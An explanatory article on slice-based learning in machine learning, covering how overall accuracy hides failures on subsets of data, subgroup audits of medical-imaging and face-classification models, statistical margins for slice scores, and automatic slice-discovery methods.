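# Slice-based learning: why average accuracy hides failures on subsets of data, and whether slice-aware models fix them

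## How an average score hides failures on part of the data

Engineers usually judge a machine-learning model by a single overall score, which is a metric such as accuracy (the share of answers that are right) computed on a whole test set. The test set consists of inputs with known answers that were not used in training. A model with a high overall score can still fail badly on a recognisable part of its inputs, such as street scenes after dark. A slice is a subset of inputs that share some property and are evaluated separately, and the slice score is the metric computed on that subset alone.

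*Slice-based Learning* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2019) proposes that engineers mark important slices with slicing functions, which are short programs that may be inaccurate. The model then gets a small extra component for each slice, to improve results on that slice without lowering the overall score. In the paper's example, a developer finds that a self-driving car fails to detect cyclists at night. The developer writes one program that recognises night from pixel brightness and another that calls a ready-made bicycle detector.

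Almost any property can define a slice. *AutoSlicer* (2022), which describes a system for testing models slice by slice, defines a slice as all the examples that satisfy a condition on their features; a condition that is always true gives the whole dataset. A class is one of the answers the model chooses among, and it usually contains several slices. Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues (2019) point out in *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* that the class "lung cancer" covers both solid and subsolid tumours. A demographic group is a slice defined by a personal attribute such as age or sex. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2023) note in *Change is Hard* that researchers build their groups from the label, an attribute or both, such as blond men in a test of recognising hair colour. Unlike groups built from both, which divide the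 data without overlap, slices can overlap, since a cyclist at night belongs to both the cyclist slice and the night slice.

### The overall score as a weighted average

Suppose that the slices do not overlap and together cover the test set. Overall accuracy is then the sum of the slice accuracies, each multiplied by the slice's share of the inputs:

overall accuracy = w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + … + wₖaₖ

If a slice contains 2% of the inputs, and a model is right on 60% of those and 97% of the rest, its overall accuracy is 0.02 × 60 + 0.98 × 97 = 96.26%. If the model failed on every input in the slice, its overall accuracy would still be 95.06%.

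If an engineer then raises accuracy on the slice from 60% to 90%, three quarters of its errors disappear, but overall accuracy rises by only 0.02 × 30 = 0.6 points. A drop of about 0.6 points on the remaining inputs, from 97% to 96.4%, would cancel that gain, and overall accuracy would then give no reason to prefer either version. Whether the two versions are equally good depends on how serious their errors are, and accuracy gives a missed cyclist the same weight as a missed parked car. For this reason, the Stanford AI Lab, in a 2019 post about the method, defined slices to include both subsets where a model underperforms and subsets where people care more about its performance.

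An estimate of a population average can hide more than an accuracy score can. *Consequential Behaviour and Representational Fairness in the Validation of Synthetic Research* (2026), which concerns simulated survey respondents, points out that such an estimate can be right for the population and wrong for every subgroup if the errors offset one another. Errors cannot offset one another in an accuracy score, because every wrong answer lowers it and right answers in other slices only reduce the effect on the average.

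### F1 and the Matthews correlation coefficient

Many results on slices come in two other metrics, both built from the four possible outcomes of a yes-or-no task: true positives (TP), false positives (FP, or false alarms), false negatives (FN, or misses) and true negatives (TN). F1 combines precision, the share of the model's positive answers that are right, with recall, the share of actual positives that it finds. It is their harmonic mean, which stays low if either of them is low:

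F1 = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN)

The Matthews correlation coefficient is the correlation between predicted and actual answers:

MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √[(TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN)]

The Matthews correlation coefficient runs from −1, when every answer is wrong, to +1, when every answer is right, and coin tossing scores about 0. Chicco and Jurman (2020), in *The advantages of the Matthews correlation coefficient*, give an example in which 91 people are sick and 9 are healthy. A classifier finds 90 of the sick people but also calls all 9 healthy people sick. Its accuracy is 0.90 and its F1 is 0.95, but its Matthews coefficient is −0.03. The healthy people are in effect a slice with an accuracy of zero, and F1 stays high despite this failure because its formula leaves out true negatives.

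Overall F1 weights each slice by its actual positives plus its predicted positives, rather than by its size. A slice with few positives of either kind therefore barely affects the score, even if it holds many inputs. F1 scores from different slices also aren't directly comparable, because F1 depends on the share of inputs that are positive. By Chicco and Jurman's formula, coin tossing earns an F1 of 0.50 when half the inputs are positive and only 0.17 when a tenth are.

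### Training applies the same weights

The standard way to fit a model is average-loss training (empirical risk minimisation), which adjusts the model to minimise the mean loss over all training examples, where the loss measures how wrong a prediction is. This mean splits by slice just as accuracy does, into w₁L₁ + w₂L₂ + … + wₖLₖ, where Lᵢ is the mean loss on slice i. If a change to the model lowers the loss on the 2% slice by 0.30 but raises it by 0.01 on everything else, the average rises by 0.98 × 0.01 − 0.02 × 0.30 = 0.0038, so the model scores better on the training objective without the change.

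This matters only where fitting the slice conflicts with fitting the rest of the data. Petersen, Holm and colleagues (2023) argue in *The path toward equal performance in medical machine learning* that a minority in the training data need not fare worse if the inputs are informative enough, and the model flexible enough, to capture the best rule for every group at once. They add that training often fails to find such a rule even when the model could represent it, because the minority has few examples and the majority dominates the objective.

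### Why a slice is weak, and when capacity helps

Slice-based learning gives a model extra capacity, meaning more parameters. Whether this helps depends on why the model does poorly on a slice. *Why Is My Classifier Discriminatory?* (Chen, Johansson and Sontag, 2018) splits a group's expected error into bias, variance and noise. Bias is the gap between the best possible prediction and the model's average prediction over many training sets. Variance comes from which examples happen to be in the training set. Noise is the error that even a perfect predictor would make from the available inputs. A more flexible model can reduce bias, and more examples reduce variance, but only measuring additional inputs reduces noise.

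Adding capacity to a model is most likely to help when **a slice follows a different decision rule** from the rest of the data. For example, when a model judges whether English sentences are grammatical, questions follow a word order that would often be an error in a statement. A shared model that isn't flexible enough to learn both rules will learn the one for statements. But extra capacity only helps if the input indicates which rule applies, as a question mark does. If two patients have identical records but different right answers, a larger model cannot tell them apart. In such cases, Petersen and colleagues recommend either separate models for the groups or additional measurements.

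**Few examples** call for nearly the opposite treatment, because a flexible model fits the quirks of a handful of cases. The remedies are more data, a simpler model or regularisation (penalties that hold a model to simpler rules). To find out whether more data would help, Chen, Johansson and Sontag train on growing samples and extrapolate each group's error. In their experiments the error falls roughly as a power of the sample size towards a floor, so if it is still falling, more examples should help. But a model can do well on a slice that makes up little of the data. *Paradoxical inflation of prediction model performance measures in minority patient subgroups* describes a model of persistent opioid use after surgery whose performance scores were substantially higher for Black patients, who were under 5% of the sample, than for White patients. The gap narrowed when the researchers compared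 patients with similar characteristics, which suggests that the mix of cases had produced part of it.

**Misleading cues** are features that accompany the right answer in most of the training data but aren't a reason for it. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues examined a chest X-ray model for collapsed lungs and found that 80% of the positive test cases showed a chest drain, a tube used to treat the condition. A model that relies on the drain does well on patients already being treated and worse on those who still need treatment.

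Studies of model size give little reason to expect that larger models alone will fix these failures. They mostly report worst-group accuracy, which is accuracy on the predefined group the model handles worst, or the error rate on that group. *An Investigation of Why Overparameterization Exacerbates Spurious Correlations* (2020) reports that larger image models did worse on the worst group when training gave extra weight to minority examples, and that models of every size did poorly on that group without the extra weight. LaBonte, Hill and colleagues found in *The Group Robustness is in the Details* (2024) that larger pretrained models generally helped, but only with a suitable way of balancing the classes.

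Sarridis, Kompatsiaris and Papadopoulos (2026) ran the widest survey, *Scaling Vision-Language Models Is Not Enough to Mitigate Bias*, testing 194 models that match images with text. In 26 comparisons where only size varied, the larger model gained an average of 2.6 points on ImageNet, a general test of image recognition. On UrbanCars, where both the background and a nearby object can mislead about the type of car, it lost an average of 4.2 points of worst-group accuracy. Worst-group accuracy rose in 12 comparisons and fell in 13, so the finding is better read as evidence that size does not reliably help than as evidence that it harms. All three studies enlarged the whole model, which is different from reserving capacity for one slice. Reserved capacity might help a model do without the chest drain, provided the training data contain enough patients without one.

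With **bad labels**, more capacity can worsen the problem, since a more flexible model can fit the errors more closely. Random errors make a model look weaker than it is. Systematic errors teach it the wrong rule, and the slice score will not reveal this if the test labels contain the same errors. Chen and colleagues cite bone X-rays with degenerative joint disease as an example of a critical, less frequent slice. But in the dataset that Oakden-Rayner and colleagues examined, this disease was present in 43% of the abnormal cases, more than fractures or metal hardware. It stood out because its visual signs were subtle and because the labels marked only 60% of such cases as abnormal, compared with 92% of fractures. An extra component for that slice would learn from the same faulty labels.

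Finally, some slices are **inherently difficult** because the input lacks information the model needs, and no architecture can recover it. But inherent difficulty is hard to establish. Breast tissue obscures part of a frontal chest X-ray, and Petersen and colleagues cite a study in which models trained only on women still did worse on women than on men for some diseases. However, *Open Challenges on Fairness of Artificial Intelligence in Medical Imaging Applications* (2024) cites later experiments that trace the sex gaps in two widely used chest X-ray collections to peculiarities of the datasets instead of anatomy.

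### The sampling error of a slice score

Before looking for a cause, an engineer needs to check whether a slice's low accuracy could be due to chance, since a slice is a smaller sample than the full test set. For an accuracy a measured on n independent inputs, the standard error is √(a(1 − a)/n), and the usual 95% margin is 1.96 times that. With 200 inputs and an accuracy of 60%, the margin is about 7 points, so the true accuracy could plausibly be between 53% and 67%. If those 200 inputs are 2% of a test set of 10,000, the overall accuracy of 96.26% has a margin of 0.4 points. Halving the margin on the slice takes four times as many inputs.

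Research test sets are often much smaller. Chen and colleagues used about 1,000 test sentences for one language task and 275 for another. A 2% slice of the larger set has about 20 sentences, and an accuracy of 60% on those would have a margin of error of about 21 points.

At such sizes the formula becomes unreliable. If a model gets all 20 sentences right, the computed margin is zero, which is absurd. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, recommend the Wilson interval, which remains sensible for small samples. For 20 right out of 20, it runs from 84% to 100%. They recommend Bayesian methods for F-scores, because F-scores are not simple averages over examples.

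Slice lift, the change in a slice's score relative to a model trained without knowledge of slices, is the quantity that matters most for slice-based learning. Suppose a new model raises the score on a slice of 200 inputs from 60% to 65%. If the two scores are treated as independent samples, the difference has a margin of error of about 9.5 points, so the gain could easily be chance. But both models answered the same inputs, so they can be compared input by input. If the new model corrects 16 of the old model's answers and gets 6 wrong that the old model got right, the margin shrinks to about 4.5 points, and the 5-point gain slightly exceeds it.

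Testing many slices also produces false alarms. Among 20 slices with no real difference, a test at the 5% level will flag one on average. *Detection and Validation of Hidden Subgroup Disparities in Clinical AI* (2026) compares each subgroup with all the remaining examples, reports Wilson intervals, and tightens the significance threshold to account for the number of comparisons. Combining attributes creates more and smaller subgroups, so the *meval* (2025) toolbox lets users set a minimum size. *Consequential Behaviour and Representational Fairness in the Validation of Synthetic Research* recommends defining subgroups before validation, based on the decision at stake rather than the data. Searching the test results for the worst slice and then quoting its score from those same results tends to overstate the problem.

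## Audits of trained models: how large the hidden gaps are

An audit scores a trained model separately on slices defined in advance or labelled by hand. It does not change the model, so it measures gaps without testing ways to close them.

The best-known early audit is the 2019 study of medical images by Oakden-Rayner and colleagues. They use the term hidden stratification for classes that contain unrecognised subsets of cases, which may affect how well a model performs. They describe three ways to measure the effect:

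- **Schema completion:** an expert writes a fuller list of subclasses in advance and labels the test set with it. Any subclass missing from the list stays hidden.
- **Error auditing:** an expert looks through the model's mistakes for a pattern. This takes less work and can turn up subclasses that nobody expected, but a rare one is easy to overlook.
- **Algorithmic measurement:** a program groups similar cases, and a person then inspects the groups with high error rates.

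Their results use sensitivity, which is another name for recall, and AUC, the area under the ROC curve. AUC is the probability that the model scores a random positive case higher than a random negative one, so random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5.

| Task | Slice | Metric | All cases | Slice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hip fracture | Subtle fractures | Sensitivity | 0.981 | 0.900 |
| Hip fracture | Cervical fractures (neck of the thigh bone) | Sensitivity | 0.981 | 0.911 |
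| Abnormal bone X-ray | Metal hardware | AUC | 0.91 | 0.98 |
| Abnormal bone X-ray | Degenerative joint disease | AUC | 0.91 | 0.76 |
| Collapsed lung | Chest drain visible | AUC | 0.87 | 0.94 |
| Collapsed lung | No chest drain | AUC | 0.87 | 0.77 |

Oakden-Rayner and colleagues report performance differences of up to 20% on clinically important subsets. They link these differences to four conditions: a subset is rare, its labels are less accurate, its visual signs are subtle, or a misleading cue is present. Their examples usually combine two of these conditions, so the study can't separate their effects. Rarity alone is a poor predictor of low performance in their data. Sensitivity for the rarest type of hip fracture, with 29 cases, was 0.957, not significantly below the overall figure. Metal hardware appeared in only 11% of the abnormal bone X-rays, but the model performed best on those.

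### Chest drains and collapsed lungs

The collapsed-lung result comes from a public collection of 112,120 chest X-rays from 30,805 patients, with labels for 14 conditions. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues studied a trained model that reproduced a well-known published one. A radiologist reviewed its errors and noticed that many of the collapsed lungs it had missed were in patients without a chest drain. The radiologist then marked which test images showed a drain, and the team computed the AUC for each subset.

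The 17-point gap matters because an untreated collapsed lung can be fatal, so a warning from the model would be useful for the patients without a drain. Most of the collapsed lungs in the test set already had a drain, so the overall AUC mostly measured performance on patients who no longer needed the diagnosis.

Later audits suggest that newer models have the same weakness, although its size varies. *Feature Quality and Adaptability of Medical Foundation Models* (Li, Dapamede and colleagues, 2025) tested eight models pretrained on large image collections and concluded that the models used chest tubes as a shortcut for recognising collapsed lungs. *Look What the Probes Dragged In! Real-World Chest X-ray Shortcuts in MedCLIP* (Pedersen, Sydendal and colleagues, 2026) trained a simple classifier on the features of MedCLIP, a medical model that matches images with text. On the same public collection,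 the classifier's AUC was 0.840 with a chest tube and 0.812 without, a gap of only about 3 points.

The smaller gap may reflect a better model, but the drain labels are also in doubt. People had marked drains only on images that showed a collapsed lung. For *Fairness and Robustness of CLIP-Based Models for Chest X-rays* (2025), researchers trained a separate model to label the rest, and Pedersen and colleagues reused those labels. By their counts, 46% of the test images without a collapsed lung had a drain, compared with 11% in the dataset that Li and colleagues used. When Pedersen and colleagues looked at five images, they found drains in three that were labeled "no drain". An audit needs correct slice labels as well as correct answers, and these slice labels may be too inaccurate to measure the gap.

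### Different class frequencies

Two slices can also have different scores because the condition is more common in one of them. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues report that the model's positive answers were right 90% of the time when a drain was present and 60% when it was absent. This metric, precision, depends on sensitivity s, specificity c (the share of actual negatives that the model recognises) and the frequency π of the condition.

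precision = sπ / (sπ + (1 − c)(1 − π))

Li and colleagues selected equal numbers of cases with and without a collapsed lung. In their data, 87% of patients with a chest tube had the condition, compared with 23% of those without one. A model with a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 90% in both groups would have a precision of 98% for patients with a tube and 70% for those without. This gap of 28 points is almost as large as the one in the 2019 audit, even though the model's sensitivity and specificity are the same in both groups. The AUC gap is therefore better evidence about chest tubes, because AUC does not depend on how common the condition is.

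A gap in accuracy can also reflect how common a condition is in each group. *Detection and Validation of Hidden Subgroup Disparities in Clinical AI* reports an audit of a model that detects enlarged hearts, using 22,281 test X-rays. Accuracy ranged from 80% to 94% across predefined patient groups, and was 83% for Black patients compared with 87% overall. But for Black patients, sensitivity was higher than overall (60% against 47%), specificity was lower (89% against 94%) and AUC was the same, at 0.86. The rounded figures imply that about 21% of the images of Black patients showed an enlarged heart, compared with 15% of all images. The model is much better at recognising normal hearts than enlarged ones, so a group with a larger share of enlarged hearts gets a lower accuracy.

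One way to remove this effect is to apply a group's own sensitivity and specificity to the overall class frequency. For Black patients this gives an accuracy of 0.15 × 60 + 0.85 × 89, or about 85%, so class frequency accounts for part of the 4-point gap. The rest arises because the model more readily classifies a Black patient's heart as enlarged, which produces both more correct detections and more false alarms. Class frequency cannot explain the model's worse performance on patients over 60, who had lower sensitivity, specificity and AUC (0.83 against 0.88) than younger patients.

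The size of a gap can also depend on the cut-off, the score above which a model's answer counts as positive. *Revisiting Performance Claims for Chest X-Ray Models Using Clinical Context* (2025) divides cases by how likely a condition was before anyone looked at the X-ray. With a single cut-off for all cases, set to give 95% specificity overall, sensitivity to collapsed lungs was 27% in the quarter of cases where the condition was least likely and 60% in the quarter where it was most likely. With a separate cut-off giving 95% specificity within each quarter, the figures were 43% and 45%. A hospital could therefore remove most of this gap by setting a cut-off for each quarter, without changing the model. For enlarged hearts, AUC fell from 0.81 in the least likely quarter to 0.73 in the most likely. Changing the cut-off can't close that gap, because AUC measures performance across all cut-offs.

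### The worst of many small groups

Audits that combine several attributes find the largest gaps. *CIFA* (Aslam, Alsayed and colleagues, 2026) tested how well two standard image models, ResNet-50 and ViT-B/16, classify faces as male or female on three public datasets. It combined demographic attributes such as race and age with features of the photograph such as brightness, sharpness and glasses, and reported the combination on which each model did worst.

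| Model | Dataset | Overall accuracy | Worst group | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | UTKFace | 92.34% | 65.91% | 26.43 |
| ResNet-50 | FairFace | 92.78% | 71.74% | 21.04 |
| ResNet-50 | CelebA | 98.94% | 91.43% | 7.51 |
| ViT-B/16 | UTKFace | 93.67% | 74.19% | 19.48 |
| ViT-B/16 | FairFace | 93.04% | 71.43% | 21.61 |
| ViT-B/16 | CelebA | 98.73% | 90.57% | 8.17 |

Aslam and colleagues found the 26-point gap only when they combined attributes. When they divided the UTKFace images by a single feature of the photograph, ResNet-50's lowest accuracy was 86.59%, on the brightest images, about 6 points below its overall accuracy.

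The reported percentages suggest how small these combined groups are. The smallest group that could produce an accuracy of 65.91% has 44 images, of which the model got 29 right. With that few images, the 95% Wilson interval for the accuracy runs from 51% to 78%. Aslam and colleagues left out groups below a minimum size but do not state the minimum.

The interval also assumes that someone chose the group before seeing the results, but this one is in the table because it had the lowest accuracy. If a model had a true accuracy of 92.34% on every group, and an auditor scored 50 groups of 44 images each, the worst group would typically score about 82%. Chance alone would therefore produce a gap of about 10 points, but almost never one of 26. The group accuracies on UTKFace had a standard deviation of 8 points, about twice what sampling error would produce in groups of 44. If the groups are around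 this size, ResNet-50 really does worse on some combinations of attributes, but its true accuracy on the lowest-scoring one is probably higher than 65.91%. Scoring the same combination on new images would give a fairer estimate.

The 7.5-point gap on CelebA is harder to interpret because selection could account for much of it. Each model was also trained only once, so a different group might rank last with another random seed.

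### Language-model benchmarks

Scores on language model benchmarks are also averages over mixed material. In *The Flaw of Averages*, Uzunoğlu, Li and Khashabi (2025) examined 19 multiple-choice benchmarks using 36 open models from five families, all well behind the best models of late 2026. Their proposed measure, HARMONY, is meant to show how evenly a model performs across the topics in a benchmark.

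The first step is to divide the questions into topics. A program treats two questions as similar if the model spreads its probabilities over possible words in a similar way for both, and it then sorts similar questions into between 2 and 20 clusters. If topic i holds a share wᵢ of the questions and the model's accuracy on it is aᵢ, overall accuracy μ is the weighted average from the previous section. Each topic then gets a closeness score, which is 1 if its accuracy equals μ and falls quickly towards 0 as the distance grows:

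Kᵢ = exp(−((aᵢ − μ)/b)²)

The width b is about 1.48 times the median distance of the topic accuracies from their own median, with a minimum of 0.02. Multiplying each closeness score by the topic's share, and dividing by the total, gives proportions that add up to 1:

pᵢ = wᵢKᵢ / (w₁K₁ + … + wₖKₖ)

HARMONY is the entropy of these proportions, scaled to lie between 0 and 1:

H = −(p₁ log p₁ + … + pₖ log pₖ) / log k

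Suppose three topics make up 50%, 30% and 20% of a benchmark, and a model scores 90%, 85% and 60% on them. Overall accuracy is 82.5% and b is 0.074. The closeness scores are 0.36, 0.89 and almost 0, so the proportions are about 0.40, 0.60 and 0, and HARMONY is 0.61. The weak topic contributes almost nothing to this result, which is close to the value for two topics with equal proportions and a third with none.

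However, HARMONY does not measure how large a gap is. If a benchmark has two topics of equal size, and a model scores 90% on one and 50% on the other, both are 20 points from the average. The topics therefore get equal proportions, and HARMONY is 1, its maximum. If the model scores the same on both topics but one of them holds 90% of the questions, HARMONY is only 0.47. Doubling every topic's distance from the average also usually leaves HARMONY unchanged, because b doubles too. Uzunoğlu and colleagues present HARMONY as a complement to topic scores, which are still needed to find the size of a gap.

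To test whether an uneven benchmark gives a misleading average, Uzunoğlu and colleagues removed questions that were very similar to others. They removed more from benchmarks with low HARMONY, up to half of the questions. The benchmarks included PubMedQA, which asks about biomedical research, and BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions. Accuracy stayed roughly the same on benchmarks that started with high HARMONY, but often changed by a statistically significant amount on those that started with low HARMONY. The pattern held when they removed the same share from every benchmark, so heavier pruning alone doesn't explain it.

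They plot these changes but don't tabulate them. However, their topic scores for BoolQ allow a rough check of how much a different mix of topics could matter. Qwen3-14B, an open model with 14 billion parameters, scored 89.3% overall and between 86.1% and 93.6% on ten topics. Counting every topic equally would leave its score at 89.3% and move the score of Qwen3-0.6B, the smallest model in the family, from 64.1% to 64.4%. So the mix of these ten topics hardly affects the BoolQ average for either model, although removing near-duplicate questions is a different kind of rebalancing and could have a larger effect.

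Some topic gaps on other tests are much larger, but they are based on very few questions. On a college physics test, Qwen3-8B scored 57.8% overall but 17.6% on the topic "Physics Phenomena and Applications", where it answered 3 of 17 questions correctly. Uzunoğlu and colleagues also point out that Qwen3-4B beat the larger Qwen3-14B on electromagnetism, by 83.3% to 66.7%, but this is a difference of one answer on six questions.

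### Causes and remedies

An audit with enough cases and sound labels can show that a gap exists and roughly how large it is, but finding the cause takes further work. *KAISEN* (Roy, Girmachew and Chavan, 2026) lists three explanations for an audit that finds no gap: there is no disparity, the auditor examined the wrong features, or the group was too small for the test to detect anything. Whether a test can detect a gap in sensitivity depends on how many positive cases the smaller group contains, which may be far below the group's total size.

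Roy and colleagues also tested a tool for diagnosing the causes of gaps, using synthetic patient data with the cause built in. The tool is meant to determine whether a model is responding to proxies, meaning data columns that stand in for group membership, or whether the group's labels are less reliable. It classified all 144 controlled cases correctly. But when they had it check the wrong columns, it identified none of 48 cases in which the model was responding to proxies, and it gave no warning. With real patient data, an auditor rarely knows which columns to check.

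The chest-drain audit has a similar limit. The pattern fits a model that has learned to look for drains, but patients without drains may also have smaller or less obvious lung collapses. Comparing two AUC scores cannot distinguish between these explanations, which call for different remedies.

Aslam and colleagues applied several training methods meant to reduce these gaps and repeated the audit. No method was best across all datasets and models. One of them, Group DRO, gives extra weight during training to whichever groups currently have the highest loss. With ResNet-50 on UTKFace, it reduced the gap between overall and worst-group accuracy from 26.43 to 16.68 points. Worst-group accuracy rose by 6.8 points, but overall accuracy fell by 2.9 points, which accounts for nearly a third of the reduction. On CelebA, Group DRO lowered both overall and worst-group accuracy.

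## Finding failing slices that nobody has named

Slice-based learning and audits with predefined groups both need someone to name the slices. Slice discovery instead searches automatically for subsets on which a model fails, and is one way to look for hidden stratification. It needs a trained model and labelled examples held back from training, because a model makes few errors on its own training data.

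If the data come with recorded attributes, such as a patient's age or the weather in a photograph, a program can test combinations of them. Otherwise, it can group examples by the features a neural network has learned and look for groups with many errors.

### Searching combinations of attributes

Chung, Kraska and colleagues (2018), in *Automated Data Slicing for Model Validation*, present Slice Finder, which defines a slice by attribute values, such as "country = Germany and gender = male". It looks for slices that are large, have short descriptions and have a clearly higher loss than the rest of the data. The measure of "clearly higher" is an effect size. If L₁ and L₂ are the mean losses inside and outside the slice, and σ₁² and σ₂² are the variances of the losses, then:

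effect size = √2 × (L₁ − L₂) / √(σ₁² + σ₂²)

An effect size of 1 means that the two average losses differ by about one standard deviation. In a test on census data, a model predicted whether each of 30,000 people earned more than $50,000. Its average loss was higher for people in professional occupations (0.45) than for men (0.41), but the effect size was smaller (0.18 against 0.28). This is because people outside the professional occupations had an average loss of about 0.33, whereas women, the comparison group for men, had an average loss of only 0.22.

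The search adds one attribute at a time:

1. Form every slice that has a single attribute value, and compute its effect size.
2. Take the slices above a chosen threshold, starting with the largest, and report those whose difference is statistically significant.
3. Add one more attribute value to each slice that failed either test, skip any combination that lies inside a reported slice, and repeat.

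Slice Finder stops searching when it has found as many slices as the user asked for. It also skips subsets of any slice it has already reported, so once it has reported men, for example, it does not check men with doctorates. This keeps the descriptions short but can hide a subset on which the model performs even worse.

*SliceLine* (Sagadeeva and Boehm, 2021) describes a faster search that ranks slices by a single score. The user sets how much a slice's error and size each count toward that score. Chung and colleagues had considered such a weighting but rejected it because users have no obvious way to choose the weight. SliceLine also starts with single attributes and then combines them. It discards a slice only for reasons, such as falling below a minimum size, that would also rule out every smaller slice inside it. Discarding slices this way and using fast matrix operations let it search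 all the combinations exactly, even in data with many attributes. *Detecting Systematic Weaknesses in Vision Models along Predefined Human-Understandable Dimensions* (2025) explains these steps using images of pedestrians, with attributes such as gender and how much something blocks the view.

The number of combinations grows quickly. Twenty attributes with five values each give 100 slices with one attribute value, 4,750 with two and 142,500 with three. The search can also find only slices that the recorded attributes can describe. For example, no combination of age and sex can specify whether a patient has a chest drain. *HiBug2* (2025) extends the approach to images without recorded attributes by generating the attributes first, and it ignores combinations with too few examples.

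The same search can compare two versions of a model. Chung and colleagues suggest replacing the loss with the new model's loss minus the old model's, to find slices that the update made worse. In *BEHAVIORBOX*, Tjuatja and Neubig (2025) similarly compare language models, but use learned features instead of attributes. They found, among other differences, that larger models were better at predicting archaic spelling.

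### Clustering learned features

A neural network turns each input into a feature vector, and inputs with similar content usually get similar vectors. Clustering methods search these vectors for regions where errors are common. GEORGE (2020) compresses the vectors to two dimensions and clusters the examples within each class. Spotlight (2022) learns a point surrounded by examples with high loss and takes the nearest examples as the slice. Domino (2022) clusters examples by both their features and the model's predictions.

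Domino assumes that each example comes from one of a fixed number of slices, and that each slice has its own typical features and predictions. In the simplified version used in *Detection and Validation of Hidden Subgroup Disparities in Clinical AI*, fitting the slices means maximising this quantity:

Σᵢ log Σⱼ P(Sⱼ) × P(zᵢ | Sⱼ) × P(ŷᵢ | Sⱼ)^γ

Here zᵢ is the feature vector of example i, ŷᵢ is the model's prediction for it, and P(Sⱼ) is the share of examples in slice j. If γ is 0, the method clusters by features alone. A larger γ favours slices whose members also get similar predictions. The original Domino also has a factor for the true label, which helps it separate errors from correct predictions.

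Yu, Zou and colleagues (2025), in *Error Slice Discovery via Manifold Compactness*, object that such methods pursue coherent slices only indirectly, through clustering. Their own method, MCSD, gives each example a weight wᵢ between 0 and 1 and maximises:

Σᵢ wᵢlᵢ + λ Σᵢ Σⱼ wᵢwⱼqᵢⱼ

The first term rewards examples with a high loss lᵢ. In the second, qᵢⱼ is 1 if example j is among the ten nearest neighbours of example i and 0 otherwise, so the term rewards examples that are close together. A limit on the total weight keeps the slice small, at 1% or 5% of the data in the case studies.

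Clustering groups examples without describing them, so someone still has to work out what each group has in common. Domino uses CLIP, a model that places images and text in the same feature space, to find candidate phrases that describe each group.

### Tests against known slices

Researchers usually test these methods on data whose failing slices are already known. They run the search without the slice labels and then check whether it recovers the slices. To compute Precision@10, they take the ten examples that most clearly belong to each discovered slice. For each known slice, they count how many of each ten belong to it and keep the highest count. They then divide these counts by ten and average them over the known slices. If the highest counts for two known slices are eight and five, Precision@10 is 0.65.

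Yu and colleagues ran four methods on 886 such tests from a public benchmark, in which the failure came from a misleading cue, a rare slice or wrong labels. Even with MCSD, the best method, only about half of the ten most typical examples belonged to the failing slice. Its Precision@10 was 0.47 to 0.61, depending on the cause, compared with 0.36 to 0.53 for Domino and 0.29 to 0.43 for Spotlight.

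*CB-SLICE* (Konforti, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues, 2026) reports higher scores with a method for concept bottleneck models. These models first predict concepts that people understand, such as the shape of a bird's bill, and then predict the class from those concepts alone. The method finds the concepts that most affect the model's wrong answers and clusters the misclassified examples by the model's predictions for those concepts.

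Konforti and colleagues used four datasets, each with two known failing slices. In Waterbirds, for example, the model does worse on waterbirds photographed on land and landbirds photographed on water. The table gives Precision@10, averaged over five runs, for models that learned the concepts first and then the classes. The k-means column shows results for ordinary clustering, which ignores errors.

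| Dataset | CB-SLICE | Domino | GEORGE | HiBug2 | Spotlight | k-means |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 0.78 | 0.72 | 0.22 | 0.20 | 0.05 | 0.11 |
| CelebA | 0.92 | 0.63 | 0.49 | 0.55 | 0.00 | 0.17 |
| MetaShift | 0.82 | 0.70 | 0.83 | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.21 |
| MNIST-Sum | 0.95 | 0.44 | 0.17 | 0.50 | 0.05 | 0.05 |

CB-SLICE had an important advantage because the concepts it was given included the attributes that define the known slices, such as the background in Waterbirds and blond hair in CelebA. Konforti and colleagues acknowledge that the method may do worse when the concepts are noisy or incomplete. Scores also depend on the test. Spotlight reached at most 0.20 here, but 0.29 to 0.43 on the benchmark that Yu and colleagues used.

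### Toxic comments and language-model benchmarks

A small amount of human labelling can replace some of the guesswork. Zhang, Wald and colleagues (2025), in *Active Slice Discovery in Large Language Models*, start with a few examples of a slice and train a classifier to recognise the rest. A person then labels whether the examples the classifier is least certain about belong to the slice, and the classifier is trained again with those labels.

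They tested this on a collection of online comments, using features from Llama 3.1 8B, an open language model. People had already defined the slices, such as comments that mention women or that drew a "disagree" reaction. For the "disagree" slice, the classifier reached 85.8% accuracy with 250 of the 12,504 available slice labels (2%). A simpler classifier with a different set of features reached 83.0% with 1,000 labels (8%). Choosing uncertain examples worked much better than choosing at random.

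These accuracies are hard to judge without knowing how common the slice is. If 80% of comments are outside it, a classifier that always answers "no" is right 80% of the time. The reduction in labels also varied between slices. With the simpler classifier, a few hundred labels were enough for comments that mention women or Christians, but accuracy on the "disagree" and "sad" slices barely improved with fewer than 1,000. Slices with characteristic words are probably easier to learn than slices defined by how readers reacted.

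Bohacek, Scherrer and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Competency Gaps in Large Language Models and Their Benchmarks*, search without any slice labels. They use a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks down a language model's internal activity into tens of thousands of separate concepts, most of them inactive at any moment. Another program gives each concept a short description. The model's score on concept c is a weighted average over the questions in a benchmark:

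score(c) = Σᵢ mᵢsᵢ / Σᵢ sᵢ

Here mᵢ is the model's score on question i, from 0 to 1, and sᵢ is the average activation of the concept in that question. If a concept has an activation of 0.9 in a question the model gets wrong and 0.1 in one it gets right, the concept's score is 0.1. Each concept acts as a slice to which questions can belong to different degrees.

Bohacek and colleagues applied the method to five small open models, all well behind the leading models of late 2026, and averaged the concept scores over ten benchmarks. Llama 3.1 8B scored well on concepts related to programming and offering help. Its weakest concepts included palindromes, cooking times and politely refusing requests.

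A low score may not mean that the model lacks a skill. Bohacek and colleagues point out that the concept may instead be active in the hardest questions. The automatic descriptions can also mislead. One of the weakest concepts was labelled as adjusting the contrast of images, although the model works only with text, and it actually responded to things like Photoshop scripts and tutorials. Scores hardly changed when the team repeatedly dropped a random 20% of the questions, with a standard deviation of 0.014. This check understates the uncertainty because the repeated samples share most of their questions. For a simple average, the standard error would be about twice that standard deviation.

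### Discovered groups in chest X-rays

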